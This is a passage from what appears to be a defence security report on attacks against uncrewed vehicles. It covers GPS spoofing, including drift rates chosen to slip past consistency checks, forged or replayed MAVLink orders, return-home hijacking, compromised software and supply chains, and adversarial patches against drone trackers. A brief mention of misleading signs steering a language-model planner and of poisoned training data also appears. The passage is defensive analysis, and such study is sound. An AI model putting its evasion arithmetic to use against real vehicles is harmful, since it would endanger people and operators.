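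Comparing satellite-derived positions with inertial sensor readings doesn't help much either. As a drone turns or speeds up, its distance from each false transmitter changes roughly as its distance from the satellite it imitates would, so the false track shows roughly the same movements as the inertial sensors.

The transmitters in a multi-antenna attack must be synchronized to within billionths of a second, which used to make such attacks mostly theoretical. *Distributed Multi-Antenna GPS Spoofing Attack using Off-the-Shelf Devices* (2025) reports a low-cost working version. An enemy in battle would still have to keep several transmitters in the right places above a defended area, so this is a more plausible threat to a valuable swarm near enemy territory than to every drone at the front.

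*Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (Park and Yoo, November 2026) describes a defence that relies on the false transmitters being close. A real satellite lies in practically the same direction from every drone, but the directions to a transmitter 5 kilometres away differ by about one degree across a swarm 90 metres wide. The transmitter's signal therefore reaches a drone at the edge slightly later than a distant source's would. For a drone at distance *q* from the centre and a transmitter at distance *d*, the extra path is about *q*²/(2*d*), or 45² ÷ 10,000, which is 20 centimetres. The attacker cannot remove this difference by delaying the whole signal, because that delays it equally for every drone.

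In simulations with 16 drones and transmitters at 5 kilometres, the method detected the attack in 13% to 60% of ten-second periods of straight flight. It detected the attack in every period when the formation turned and the receivers measured signal frequency precisely. The countermeasure proposed with GNSS-WASP detected it in at most 5% of periods. Even a 13% detection rate would be useful. If the periods were independent, it would give about a 98% chance of at least one alarm over five minutes, though false alarms would also accumulate. Nobody has yet flown the system. An attacker can evade it by moving the transmitters further away, but doubling the swarm's width quadruples the distance required.

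An enemy can also disrupt a swarm by spoofing only one member. In *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2026), one simulated drone receives a position that is wrong by 5 or 10 metres and passes it to its neighbours. A neighbour moves to restore the formation and hits an obstacle or another drone. The search software found such collisions in 28% of missions with five drones and a 5-metre error, the most resistant case, and in every mission with 15 drones, a 10-metre error and a different control algorithm.

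These figures are for windless conditions and an attacker who knows the swarm's route and control algorithm. But the result exposes a weakness in common defences, which tend to ignore errors below about 10 metres because ordinary GPS errors can be that large. The spoofed drone may also fly on unharmed, so investigators who examine only the wreckage could miss the cause.

### The consistency check

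Navigation software can compare each satellite position with the position it expected. It predicts where the vehicle should be from its last position and measured movement, then divides the difference by the error it expects:

*r* = |measured position − predicted position| ÷ √(prediction error² + measurement error²)

If *r* exceeds a threshold, the software rejects the satellite reading. Suppose the prediction is typically wrong by 3 metres and the satellite reading by 4. The expected difference between them is √(3² + 4²), or 5 metres. With a threshold of 3, the software rejects any reading that differs from the prediction by more than 15 metres. A sudden jump of 50 metres gives *r* = 50/5 = 10, so the software rejects the reading.

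A lower threshold would catch smaller jumps but reject more genuine readings. Even at 3, if the errors follow a normal distribution, about one genuine reading in 370 fails, which at one reading per second means a false alarm about every six minutes. Designers therefore have good reasons to loosen the limit or wait for several failures in a row, but both choices make spoofing harder to detect.

The limit also changes during a flight. If an enemy jams satellite navigation first, the prediction relies on inertial sensors and becomes less certain. An uncorrected acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, produces an 18-metre position error after one minute. Allowing for such an error widens the limit in this example to about 56 metres, so the same 50-metre jump now passes.

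A slow drift can pass without any jamming. After accepting a reading, the software moves its estimate part of the way towards it. With the errors above, a standard filter moves the estimate by 3² ÷ (3² + 4²), or 36% of the difference. If the false position drifts by half a metre per second, the gap between measured and predicted position grows until each correction matches the drift, at 0.5 ÷ 0.36, or about 1.4 metres. That is far below the 15-metre limit, yet after ten minutes the estimate is wrong by about 300 metres. In this simple filter, ignoring noise, any drift slower than 5.4 metres per second would pass.

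Researchers have designed attacks to exploit this weakness. *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing* (2025) describes one that shifts the spoofed position gradually to avoid the abrupt changes such checks detect, although the attacker has to stay close to the drone. *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (2025) explores how far spoofing can go when the autopilot rejects anomalous readings. Its method moves the autopilot's internal estimate towards a value the attacker chooses, without access to the autopilot.

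An independent sensor can expose the drift if the software never corrects the sensor's record with satellite readings. Suppose a truck travels at 10 metres per second and its wheel measurements are typically wrong by 1% of the distance covered. After 30 seconds, the wheel error is about 3 metres and the satellite error is still 4 metres, so the limit is again 15 metres. The drift of half a metre per second has also reached 15 metres and is about to fail the check.

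This protection has a limit too, because a drift below 0.3 metres per second, or 3% of the truck's speed, stays inside the growing wheel error indefinitely. Over the convoy's 80-kilometre route, a 3% drift adds up to 2.4 kilometres. The truck therefore also needs an occasional position fix from something that neither the enemy's transmitter nor the wheel error can affect, such as a recognised landmark.

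A cumulative check works because ordinary errors point in both directions and tend to cancel, while a drift builds up in one direction. In the example, ordinary differences would add up to about 5√*n* metres after *n* readings, while the drift adds roughly 1.4*n*. The drift's total exceeds three times the ordinary one after about 117 readings, or two minutes, when the position is wrong by nearly 60 metres. A common version, called CUSUM, subtracts a small allowance each time so that ordinary noise doesn't build up. But many filters also adjust their estimate of speed, so they gradually absorb a steady drift and the total stops growing. An independent sensor is therefore more dependable than a cumulative check.

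### What each navigation defence stops and costs

Military satellite signals use encrypted codes, so an enemy without the key can't generate convincing counterfeits. This stops the method the Texas group used, but an enemy can still record genuine signals and rebroadcast them late, which misleads receivers because they calculate position partly from arrival times. Tibaldo and colleagues cite an attack of this type on Galileo, the European system, which authenticates its civil navigation messages. Encrypted receivers also require controlled equipment and regular key changes, which is awkward for drones that a unit loses every week. A vehicle that switches to civil signals when an enemy jams the military ones loses the protection of encryption. Shepard and colleagues mention this as one conjecture about how Iran could have captured the RQ-170.

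Genuine signals come from many directions across the sky, while a spoofer on a hill transmits from one. A directional array of small antennas can reduce reception from that direction, which also helps against jamming. But an array can suppress at most one fewer source than it has antennas, and GNSS-WASP places its transmitters in the directions of the real satellites. Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)*, judge that antenna arrays for protecting radio links are often too large and power-hungry for small multirotor drones. Trucks and large aircraft can carry them more easily.

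Inertial sensors are a good check on sudden changes, but their error grows with the square of time, so the 18-metre error after one minute would reach 1.8 kilometres after ten. Better sensors drift far more slowly but cost far more, which may be justified for a submarine or a large armed aircraft, but not for an expendable scout.

Cameras can compare the ground with stored images, and a radar altimeter can match the rise and fall of the terrain with a height map. Both methods give an absolute position without satellites, so they can expose a spoofer that moves a whole swarm by the same amount. Park and Yoo note that checks comparing the drones only with each other can't detect such a shift. Both methods need current maps and a capable onboard computer, and they work badly over water or featureless desert. Cameras also struggle in fog and darkness, and an enemy may be able to deceive them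 by altering the scene they record.

Some cheaper defences work inside the satellite receiver. A power monitor detects a spoofer that also jams, but usually misses a counterfeit signal only slightly stronger than the real one. A receiver can also search for distortion where the two signals overlap, though reflections from buildings produce similar distortion. *SemperFi*, by Sathaye, LaMountain and colleagues, describes a single-antenna receiver that recovers the genuine signal during an attack and estimates the true position. This would be more useful than an alarm to an aircraft that cannot stop when it detects an attack.

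None of these defences is enough alone, and the best combination depends on the vehicle. The convoy's trucks already measure wheel rotation, so a separate wheel record plus occasional landmarks would probably give the most protection for the money. Shepard and colleagues proposed a practical standard for any of these defences, under which a navigation system should either be unaffected by a set of realistic attacks or detect them and switch to a mode that works without GPS. Nine years later, in its *A44 Final Report* (2021), ASSURE, a university alliance that studies drones for the US aviation regulator, was still asking standards bodies for better safeguards.

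### Forged and replayed orders

Cryptography can do much more for the command link, because the operator and the vehicle can share a secret before the mission. Encryption prevents an enemy from reading an order. Authentication shows that the order came from someone who holds the right key and that nobody has changed it on the way.

Encryption alone doesn't prevent an enemy from altering an order. With some common ciphers, changing one bit of the encrypted message changes the same bit of the decrypted order. An enemy who knows where the coordinates appear in the message could alter them without being able to read them. To authenticate an order, the sender feeds it and a secret key into a mathematical function that produces a short tag. The vehicle recalculates the tag with its own copy of the key and rejects the order if the two tags differ.

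Sonaglio, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *When Connectivity Is Not Enough*, simulated an attack on a 5G phone network carrying drone commands. The network encrypts only the radio signal between a phone or drone and the base station. The researchers took control of a base station and rewrote the navigation orders passing through it. The simulated drone followed the altered orders while the operator's session looked normal. Encrypting the next stretch of the network did not help because the orders had already been altered. Authenticating the orders from the ground station to the drone blocked the attack, and commands still took about 20 milliseconds to arrive.

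An enemy may be able to reuse a genuine order without understanding it. If someone records an authenticated "land" message and transmits it again a week later, its authentication tag will still be correct. To prevent this, each order needs a counter or timestamp inside the authenticated part, and the vehicle must refuse any order that is not newer than the last one it accepted.

Authentication does not ensure that a message arrives. In another experiment by Sonaglio and colleagues, unwanted traffic on a commercial network core caused the loss of 6% to 16% of drone commands, even though no messages were forged and the connection still appeared to work. An operator who sees that the drone is connected may not realise that an order to turn back never arrived.

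### Message signing in MAVLink

MAVLink is a widely used message format for small drones, including those that run the open-source autopilots PX4 and ArduPilot. Its first version has no authentication, so anyone who can transmit on the right frequency can inject commands. The second version adds optional message signing.

According to MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)*, a signed message carries 13 extra bytes, which identify the link and contain a timestamp and a 48-bit signature. The sender computes the signature from the message, the timestamp and a secret key. The vehicle discards a message if its signature is wrong, or if its timestamp is earlier than the last one on the same stream or more than a minute behind the vehicle's own time. With about 281 trillion possible signatures, an enemy making 1,000 random guesses a second would need about 9,000 years on average to forge one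 message. An enemy would therefore be much more likely to succeed by stealing the key.

Many operators never turn signing on. PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing* states that signing is off by default and that PX4 accepts every message until someone turns it on and loads a key. In March 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned in *ICSA-26-090-02* that an attacker with access to the MAVLink interface could run arbitrary commands on a PX4 vehicle's computer, and it listed the defence industry among the affected sectors. *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025) says that an intruder could redirect a vehicle that doesn't use signing while forging the routine messages that make the link look healthy. The analysis had not yet tested this attack in simulation, but the attack follows directly from the missing authentication.

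Signing leaves gaps even when it is on. PX4 always accepts a few unsigned safety messages, including reports of nearby aircraft and collision warnings. This makes sense because some equipment can't sign messages, but a forged warning might provoke an evasive turn. Signing also doesn't encrypt messages, so an enemy can read the orders and learn the vehicle's route.

Key management is harder than the mathematics of signing. Every device that can check a MAVLink signature can also create one, because both ends hold the same secret. *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* (2026) notes that all devices in a signed MAVLink network have to share a key. If a force uses one key for all its drones, a single captured vehicle or lost laptop compromises the fleet. Separate keys for each vehicle limit the damage but require more work before every mission. PX4 accepts new keys only over a USB cable, which prevents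 a remote attacker from changing them but also prevents a unit from replacing a stolen key while its drones are in the air.

PX4 stores its latest timestamp during a proper shutdown, but most users just pull out the battery. The drone may then restart with the timestamp from the day someone loaded the key. Until it learns the current time or receives a newer signed message, it could accept replayed orders that were recorded since that day.

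A wrong clock can also make a vehicle reject valid orders. When Sonaglio and colleagues set the ground station's clock back to 2020, the drone rejected its commands. MAVLink recommends that vehicles without their own clock take the time from GPS, so a spoofer could in principle push a drone's time far into the future, and the drone would then reject its operator's orders as old. A force that relies on signed commands should therefore test them during satellite spoofing as well as under normal conditions.

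### When the way home is false

Small drones that lose their command link usually hover, land or return to where they took off. Sharifi and colleagues report that most rely on GPS alone to return.

"Return home" removes the spoofer's hardest problem, knowing the point *w* that the autopilot is trying to reach. Once the link fails, *w* is a fixed place that the enemy may have learned by watching launches, and no operator can step in. If the enemy wants the drone to land in a field 8 kilometres north of its base, the spoofer has to shift the drone's reported position 8 kilometres south. When the reported position matches the base, the drone is above the field and begins to land. Iran says it captured the RQ-170 in essentially this way.

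The enemy still has to build up the shift without failing the consistency check. At 5 metres per second, just under the limit in the earlier example, that would take about 27 minutes, so any independent sensor that works for half an hour would help the defender a lot.

The stored home position can be wrong. Autopilots commonly record it from a satellite fix at take-off. If spoofing shifts that fix and then stops, the drone will navigate correctly but still return to the wrong place. *Mission (Im)Possible* (2026) notes that MAVLink messages can also set the home position and the boundary the drone must stay inside. On an unsigned link, an enemy could change the home position and then jam the link.

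An enemy can sometimes trigger the fallback without a jammer near the vehicle. Sonaglio and colleagues crashed parts of the core of their simulated phone network while a drone was moving between base stations. The drone lost contact and abandoned its mission, although nobody had tampered with it or its messages.

Every other fallback also has a weakness, so the designer has to choose the least harmful outcome for the mission. Hovering drains the battery over a place the enemy chose, and landing may hand the enemy an intact drone. At a minimum, the operator should check the stored home position against a map before launch. If the vehicle loses its link and its navigation sources disagree, it should treat this as a probable attack and navigate without satellites. Before landing, it should confirm the site another way, such as by recognising it with a camera or receiving an authenticated signal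 from the ground.

### What more autonomy removes

Switching off the radio removes the threats to the command link but not those to the satellite receiver.

| Problem | Remotely piloted by radio | Stored satellite route, radio off | Cameras and stored maps, radio off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged or replayed orders | Serious without authentication | Removed | Removed |
| Jammed command link | Triggers the fallback | No effect | No effect |
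| False satellite position | A pilot may notice | Serious | Little effect if the vehicle ignores satellites |
| Altered route or map | A pilot may notice | Serious | Serious |
| Need to stop a misdirected vehicle | Possible while the link works | Impossible | Impossible |

The middle arrangement is the weakest against spoofing, but it is common because following stored coordinates is much easier to engineer than recognising terrain. An operator who still wants to be able to stop a vehicle can compromise by having it accept a few authenticated orders, such as "abort", and reject new destinations.

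A swarm may still depend on radio after it stops communicating with its operators. Its members exchange positions to avoid each other, so one false position can spread through the group, as it did in Yao and colleagues' simulations. Authentication between the drones would not have helped, because the false position came from a genuine member whose navigation signals had been spoofed.

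## Compromised software, parts and captured vehicles

Even if a vehicle checks the signature on every order, hostile software already running on board can make it serve an enemy. That software may arrive in an update, inside a supplier's part or on a mechanic's USB stick. Janes, a defence information company, notes that large military drones such as the American MQ-9 Reaper generally have robust encryption but are vulnerable if an enemy compromises their updates, ground stations or suppliers.

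### From a minor part to the controls

An intruder in a truck's entertainment system might be able to reach its brakes, since researchers have demonstrated similar attacks on ordinary cars. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how Tadayoshi Kohno and Stefan Savage showed in 2010 that they could replace the software on every computer in a car through its diagnostic port. A year later they did this without touching the car. One method used a song that played normally on a PC but caused a buffer overflow in the car's CD player and made it run their code.

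That attack needed two weaknesses: a bug that let outsiders run code in a minor part, and a network that let that part reprogram all the others. Engineers will never find every bug in every minor part, so removing the second weakness is more dependable. The design rule is to separate the parts so that each can send only the messages its job requires. A truck's camera has to send pictures to the navigation software, but it does not need to send anything to the brakes.

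Designers can separate parts by giving each its own computer, which adds weight and cost. More often, several programs share a processor and rely on the operating system to keep them apart. The operating system's core, the kernel, has unrestricted access to the machine, so one bug there can undo all the separation.

### The HACMS programme

In August 2012 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, began the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme to find out whether software written with mathematical proofs could make vehicles much harder to take over. The researchers worked on a hobbyist quadcopter, Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter, a ground robot and an American car.

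A red team led by Draper Laboratory attacked the original vehicles first and took over all four. It spent about a month on each, which programme manager Kathleen Fisher called "not a particularly significant level of effort", according to Seffers and Ackerman's *Software Increases Unmanned Craft Survivability*. The testers connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and then flew the quadcopter themselves. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (2018), by seL4's developers, reports that the testers could have crashed the Little Bird or diverted it anywhere.

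Under the programme's threat model, attackers had complete knowledge of the design, including the source code, but no physical access. Fisher and colleagues explain that remote attacks mattered most because one attack could hit many vehicles at once. To keep the work manageable, they also assumed the hardware was sound.

The programme had three 18-month phases, and the red team attacked the vehicles again at the end of each. In the first phase, researchers rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in Ivory, a new programming language that rules out memory errors like the one in the CD player. They proved that the quadcopter would discard any malformed or unauthenticated message, and that any genuine message that arrived would eventually take effect. The red team then had six weeks and all the code and documents, but could not break in by radio.

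Few forces could afford to rewrite all the software on a working vehicle. In the second phase, the researchers therefore added a computer running ordinary, unverified Linux and camera software, and relied on the seL4 kernel to contain that software.

### What the seL4 proofs establish

seL4 consists of about 10,000 lines of code in the C language. A program running on seL4 can't reach a device or another program directly. It needs a capability, a token held by the kernel that identifies one object and what the program may do with it. If the camera program has no capability for the link to the flight computer, it can't send anything over that link, even if an attacker controls it completely.

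The central proof establishes functional correctness, which means that the C code never does anything its specification doesn't allow. Further proofs build on it:

- **Authority confinement:** no program ever gains more access than the written policy predicts.
- **Integrity:** no program can change data that the policy doesn't let it change.
- **Confidentiality:** no program can learn another's information without permission.

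For some processors, a further proof shows that the compiled program matches the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. The correctness proof runs to about 480,000 lines, and software checks every step. The verified kernel isn't much slower than a similar unverified one. In one benchmark, it took 227 processor cycles to pass a message between programs, compared with 206 for the unverified kernel.

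### Attacks from inside the aircraft

Each HACMS aircraft had a flight computer that kept it in the air and a mission computer that handled communications and the camera. A small component on the mission computer checked each order from the ground and passed only genuine ones to the flight computer. The camera software ran in its own Linux compartment and could send messages only to a trusted component.

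This time the researchers gave the red team administrator rights in the Linux compartment, as if an earlier attack had already succeeded there. After six weeks the team had neither escaped from the compartment nor disrupted the flight of either aircraft. In one test the team attacked from on board the quadcopter during flight and wrecked its camera software, but the quadcopter kept flying normally.

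The last phase added attacks by insiders and suppliers. In February 2017 the Little Bird flew a mission near Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot aboard. During the flight, rogue camera software and a virus from a maintenance USB stick attacked its mission computer. The attack compromised some subsystems, but the pilot never had to touch the controls.

Boeing's engineers, who were not specialists in formal proof, did most of the work to convert the Little Bird. They first ran the old software unchanged on seL4 in a virtual machine, a simulated computer. This added no security by itself, but it let them split the software into compartments with narrow channels between them. They then rewrote the most sensitive parts as small components and left the camera software in Linux. An army could follow the same steps with a truck it already owns.

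These are strong results, because the testers had far more access than most enemies would. But six weeks is short compared with the years a government might spend. Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017) credits the builders with "an unprecedented level of security" against many important types of attack, but reports that vulnerabilities remained at the end of the programme. Ruling out memory errors does not prevent replay attacks, in which a vehicle accepts an old order a second time, and Draper's team had also found one by hand in software written in the programme's own languages.

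### What a proof leaves out

seL4's proofs apply only if the assumptions listed in its *What the Proofs Assume* hold. The hardware must work as documented and must not have been tampered with. The main proof doesn't cover about 340 lines of low-level code on Arm processors and 1,200 lines of start-up code, so these have to be correct. Devices that can write directly to memory must not overwrite the kernel. The confidentiality proof also leaves out timing channels, through which a program might infer a secret from how long something takes.

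An enemy may be able to break the hardware assumption on purpose. *Glitch in the Sky* (Hsiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that disturb the voltage in a drone's flight controller so that the fault spreads into the running software. An enemy with a captured drone in a laboratory could do this far more easily than an attacker at a distance.

Experience with CompCert, a compiler with its own correctness proof, suggests that testers of a vehicle that uses seL4 should concentrate on the proof's assumptions and the unverified code. John Regehr tested C compilers with random programs and reported 325 bugs in 2011. The bugs in CompCert were in a section that the proof didn't cover and in its model of the hardware. In CompCert's verified core, Regehr did not find the kind of errors he had found in every other compiler.

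The specification can also be wrong or incomplete. HACMS gave the Little Bird a verified monitor that kept it inside a set area. If such a monitor gets the aircraft's position from a spoofed satellite receiver, it will work as specified while the aircraft leaves the area. Separation stops a compromised camera from commanding the motors, but the camera can still send false pictures through its permitted channel. The Little Bird's mission software checked the camera's data, but such checks are much harder if the vehicle steers mainly by what its camera shows.

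Finally, each proof covers a particular version of the kernel on a particular type of processor. Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains the proofs, completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors only in August 2026. In June it finished the correctness proof for a version of seL4 that lets urgent and less urgent tasks share a processor safely, but only for RISC-V processors. Work on running seL4 across several processor cores was still under way in April. A buyer should ask which proofs apply to the vehicle's exact configuration.

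### The falling cost of proof

Verifying the seL4 kernel took about 20 person-years, 11 for the proof itself and nine for the methods and tools behind it. Designing and writing the kernel took two. With that much work required, a military force could verify a few small, critical components at most.

AI has made some proofs much less work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its Claude model, working with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries in a few weeks. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program many varied inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned the tests into theorems about every possible input up to a set size, and independent proof-checking software confirmed them.

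The proofs came to 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026). That is about 1.5 million lines per library, three times as many as for seL4, but length is a poor measure of a proof's strength. *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (EconoTimes, 2026) explains that the proofs cover specified entry points and do not show that the libraries have no other bugs.

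| | seL4 | The 123 libraries | A whole vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the proof shows | The kernel follows its specification and keeps programs apart | 239 entry points finish without a crash, memory error or failed internal check | The vehicle would have to act only as its commander intends |
| Software | One kernel | Programs that do one thing at a time | Many programs running at once on several computers |
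| Conditions | Sound hardware and start-up code | Inputs under 64 MB, on a simplified model of a processor and Linux | Real sensors, weather and enemies |
| Effort | About 20 person-years | A few weeks | Unknown |

Formally verifying a whole vehicle is still a long way off. A program that never crashes can still steer a truck into a river. A vehicle's control programs also have to keep running and respond in time, whereas the library proofs concern programs that process an input and exit. Nobody has a precise specification of "recognise a pedestrian" to check a learned component against. Writing for a verification company, Tolmach and Klaus argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and modelling the system accurately.

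The new method could still help vehicles soon. Proofs that code can't crash or corrupt memory suit software that reads radio messages, map files or updates, where an enemy can use a malformed input to break in. HACMS researchers advised against verifying existing code because experts had to work out afterwards what it was supposed to do. That advice now looks outdated for simple properties, although Claude had to fix bugs in some of the libraries first.

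Armed forces have been slow to adopt even the older proofs. After HACMS, Congress told the Pentagon to study such methods (Fisher, *Formal Methods at Scale*), but a study is much weaker than a purchasing requirement. Eight years after the Little Bird's flight, Collins Aerospace (2025) reported an initial integration of seL4 with its mission software for aircraft.

### Signed updates and checks at start-up

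Updates are normally allowed to replace the software that enforces the separation, so they need their own protection. Broberg, the drone security specialist, told UST Media that attackers can use insecure update processes to plant vulnerabilities in uncrewed aircraft.

The usual defence against false software updates is a digital signature. The maker computes a short fingerprint of the update and signs the fingerprint with a private key. The vehicle checks the signature with the matching public key. The public key can't create signatures, so an enemy who takes a vehicle apart and finds the key still can't sign a false update.

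An old software version with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so an enemy could reinstall it. To prevent this, each update needs a version number inside the signed part, and the vehicle has to refuse any update with a lower number than the installed version. If a new version turns out to be faulty, the maker can sign the old software again under a higher number.

Signing does not help if someone corrupts the software before the maker signs it. Intruders did this in 2020 to SolarWinds, an American maker of network software, which estimated that up to 18,000 customers installed the altered product. Such an attack is harder if two people at separate organisations must build the software independently and compare the results. A force can also try each update on a few vehicles before installing it on the rest, though this delays urgent fixes.

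Start-up checks, often called secure boot, catch software installed outside the update process. A small, unalterable program built into the processor verifies the next program before running it. That program verifies the one after it, and so on up to the kernel and applications. These checks support the seL4 proofs, which assume that the kernel loaded correctly. The checks should also cover maps, routes and settings, because an altered route file can misdirect a truck even when its software is genuine.

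Secure boot doesn't detect an intruder who exploits a bug after the vehicle has started. Designers also have to decide what the vehicle does when a boot check fails. A truck can stay in the depot, but an aircraft whose computer restarts in flight needs a second verified copy of its software to fall back on.

### Foreign parts

A signature can't reveal a malicious circuit or back door that the manufacturer put in. American law deals with this risk mainly by banning equipment from certain countries. The defence act for fiscal 2020 bars the Pentagon from buying or operating drones made in China, with some exceptions and waivers. It also covers drones made elsewhere if their flight controllers, radios, cameras, gimbals, ground control systems or operating software are Chinese. Congress later added Russia, Iran and North Korea. A similar ban on lidar, the laser sensors that many ground robots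 use to detect obstacles, took effect on 30 June 2026.

Rules for the civilian market also affect military suppliers. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new models of drones and critical drone components made in any foreign country. In January 2026 it exempted products on the Pentagon's list of vetted drones, and those with enough American content, until the start of 2027.

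These rules make it harder for a hostile government to order a manufacturer to tamper with a part. But they are a crude test, because they involve no inspection of the part and don't protect against a bribed programmer in a friendly country. It also helps to keep an inventory of each vehicle's chips and software libraries, so that when a flaw becomes public, the force can find the affected vehicles within hours.

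In a vehicle that uses separation, inspectors should start with processors, memory and devices that have unrestricted access to memory. No kernel can contain the processor it runs on, and a device with that access could overwrite the kernel. A suspect camera on a narrow channel is a smaller risk. The Little Bird kept to its intended area even with a camera that carried malicious software from the start.

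### What a captured vehicle gives away

An enemy who captures a vehicle intact gets its software, stored routes, radio settings and any secret keys it carries. The HACMS threat model excluded physical access, so the programme's results do not show that a vehicle can protect this information in an enemy laboratory.

Giving each vehicle a different key limits the harm. A depot doesn't need to store thousands of unrelated keys to do this. It can keep one master key, *K*, and calculate the key for vehicle number *i* as

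*k*ᵢ = *F*(*K*, *i*)

where *F* is a function that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. An enemy who extracts the key of truck 7 can impersonate truck 7 but can't work out *K* or the key of truck 8. The master key becomes the most valuable secret in the system and should never leave the depot.

A convoy complicates this because the lead truck sends the same instructions to all its followers. If it authenticates them with a secret that the five followers share, whoever captures one follower can imitate the leader. The lead truck should instead sign its instructions with a private key, as a software maker does, and give the followers only the public key. Signatures are longer than the codes made with a shared secret and take more computing, but a truck can easily handle that.

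Commanders may not know for hours that a vehicle has been captured, and other vehicles keeping radio silence won't receive a warning to reject its keys. Keys that expire after one mission limit the damage in both cases. Special chips can make keys harder to extract, and a vehicle can erase its keys when someone opens its case. But if the erasure mechanism is too sensitive, a hard landing could trigger it and cut off a working vehicle.

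New keys also don't fix flaws that the captured truck shares with the rest of the fleet. After a capture, the force has to assume the enemy is studying the software and should repair known flaws in the remaining vehicles first.

### From one vehicle to the fleet

A compromised vehicle that is still in contact with its own side can be more dangerous than one in a laboratory. The security researcher Aleks (2026) audited six popular programs and software libraries for controlling drones that use the MAVLink message format, including Mission Planner and QGroundControl. All six had the same basic flaw of trusting the drone too much. Aleks reported 14 findings, including two complete attacks that take over the operator's computer.

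In such an attack, the infected drone sends a report that exploits a bug in the station's software, and the station starts running the attacker's code. The station holds the keys for every drone it controls, so the attacker can send all of them properly authenticated orders, even if each drone has a separate key. The number of drones at risk depends on how many the station controls, and Aleks notes that operators are moving towards more drones and fewer stations.

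An infected drone might also attack its neighbours directly. Laskov (2026) points out in *Hacking a drone to attack the hive or control station* that the drones in a group already trust each other to some extent. An intruder could, for example, use the PX4 flaw that CISA publicised in March. BeyondMachines' *Critical Authentication Bypass in PX4 Autopilot Allows Remote Drone Takeover* recommends message signing as the remedy, but an infected drone that shares the group's key can sign its messages like any other member.

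In the convoy table, a returned truck infects the fleet through the workshop. Kohno and Savage demonstrated the step from workshop to vehicle by putting a virus on a repair shop's diagnostic computer, which passed it to a car when a mechanic plugged the computer in. A depot can reduce this risk by wiping the diagnostic computer after each truck and restoring it from a signed copy.

The rule that protected the Little Bird also works for control stations. The software that reads a drone's reports should run in its own compartment, with no access to the keys or to the other drones' links. The keys can be kept in a separate device that signs an order only after the operator approves it. The device needs its own small screen, because an infected station could show the operator one destination and submit another for signing. Approving each order this way is practical for a convoy that receives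 a few orders a night, but not for a pilot steering a drone by joystick.

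## Deceived sensors and corrupted training data

A truck that verifies every order and runs only genuine software still relies on its cameras and laser scanner, which an enemy can deceive from the roadside by placing a deceptive object in view or sending false signals into a sensor. If a language model plans the truck's actions, a misleading sign may be enough to misdirect it. An enemy who can tamper with the developer's training data could make the truck misbehave whenever a particular mark is in view.

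Researchers have tried all four methods on real hardware, though mostly on small machines at short range. The results depend heavily on what the attacker knows. In a white-box test, the attacker has the complete learned model, as an enemy might after taking a captured vehicle apart. In a black-box test, the attacker can only watch how the model responds.

### An umbrella that draws drones closer

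Many camera drones can follow a person without a pilot. Tracking software draws a box around the person in each video frame, and the drone flies forwards or backwards to keep the box the same size. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) exploited this with an umbrella printed with a pattern. When the person opens the umbrella towards the drone, the pattern makes the software shrink the box to a small part of the umbrella. The drone then flies closer, as it would if the person had moved away.

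An object's apparent size is proportional to its true size divided by its distance. Suppose a drone follows a person 1.6 metres tall from 12 metres away, and its tracking box shrinks to a patch of umbrella 0.4 metres tall. The drone must approach to 3 metres (12 × 0.4 ÷ 1.6) before the patch looks as big as the person did. Some umbrella patterns contain progressively finer detail, so the box keeps shrinking as the drone approaches.

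In the white-box tests, someone carried a drone towards the umbrella until the box regained its original size. The two patterns with finer detail brought the drone within half a metre every time. The researchers then flew three commercial drones whose software they had not seen, ten times each. In six of its ten flights, a DJI Mini 4 Pro that started 12 metres away came within 9 metres, close enough for a net gun. The DJI Neo and the HoverAir, two lighter drones that follow from only about 2 metres, crashed in six and eight flights respectively.

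These tests are unusually realistic, with real aircraft in flight and an attacker who lacked the software. But six successes in only ten flights are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 26% to 88%. Only one of the printed patterns worked on the commercial drones. Xie and colleagues designed the patterns for distances under 20 metres, though ground tests suggested they might work at 30 or 40. A military scout watching from several hundred metres would see the pattern in far less detail, unless it had a powerful zoom lens.

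Hiding a vehicle from an aircraft overhead seems to be harder. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, designed a roof decal using only colours their printer could reproduce. In simulated images from almost directly above, the decal defeated the software it was designed against in 69% of cases at 19 to 30 metres, but only 4% at 50 to 63 metres. A camera at altitude averages away fine detail. If each pixel covers 5.6 centimetres, a two-metre decal is about 36 pixels across.

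They also printed the decal, stuck it on two model cars and photographed them at distances that matched the simulated altitudes. The detector still found the car in all 21 usable cases. Zero successes in 21 trials are consistent with a true success rate of up to 13.3%, slightly above the 12.1% from simulation, so the test doesn't prove that the decal fails outside simulation. The decal hid the car in only one photograph, which the researchers left out of the count because it was taken from closer range.

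In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) had more success with a real car and a roof patch over a metre long. The patch cut the detector's confidence to between about 20% and 34% of its normal level. They had full knowledge of the detector, an old one. In their digital tests, strips on the ground around the car worked best, but outdoors the roof patch did better. A defender can't rely on simulation alone to decide which version of an attack to prepare for.

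### False laser returns

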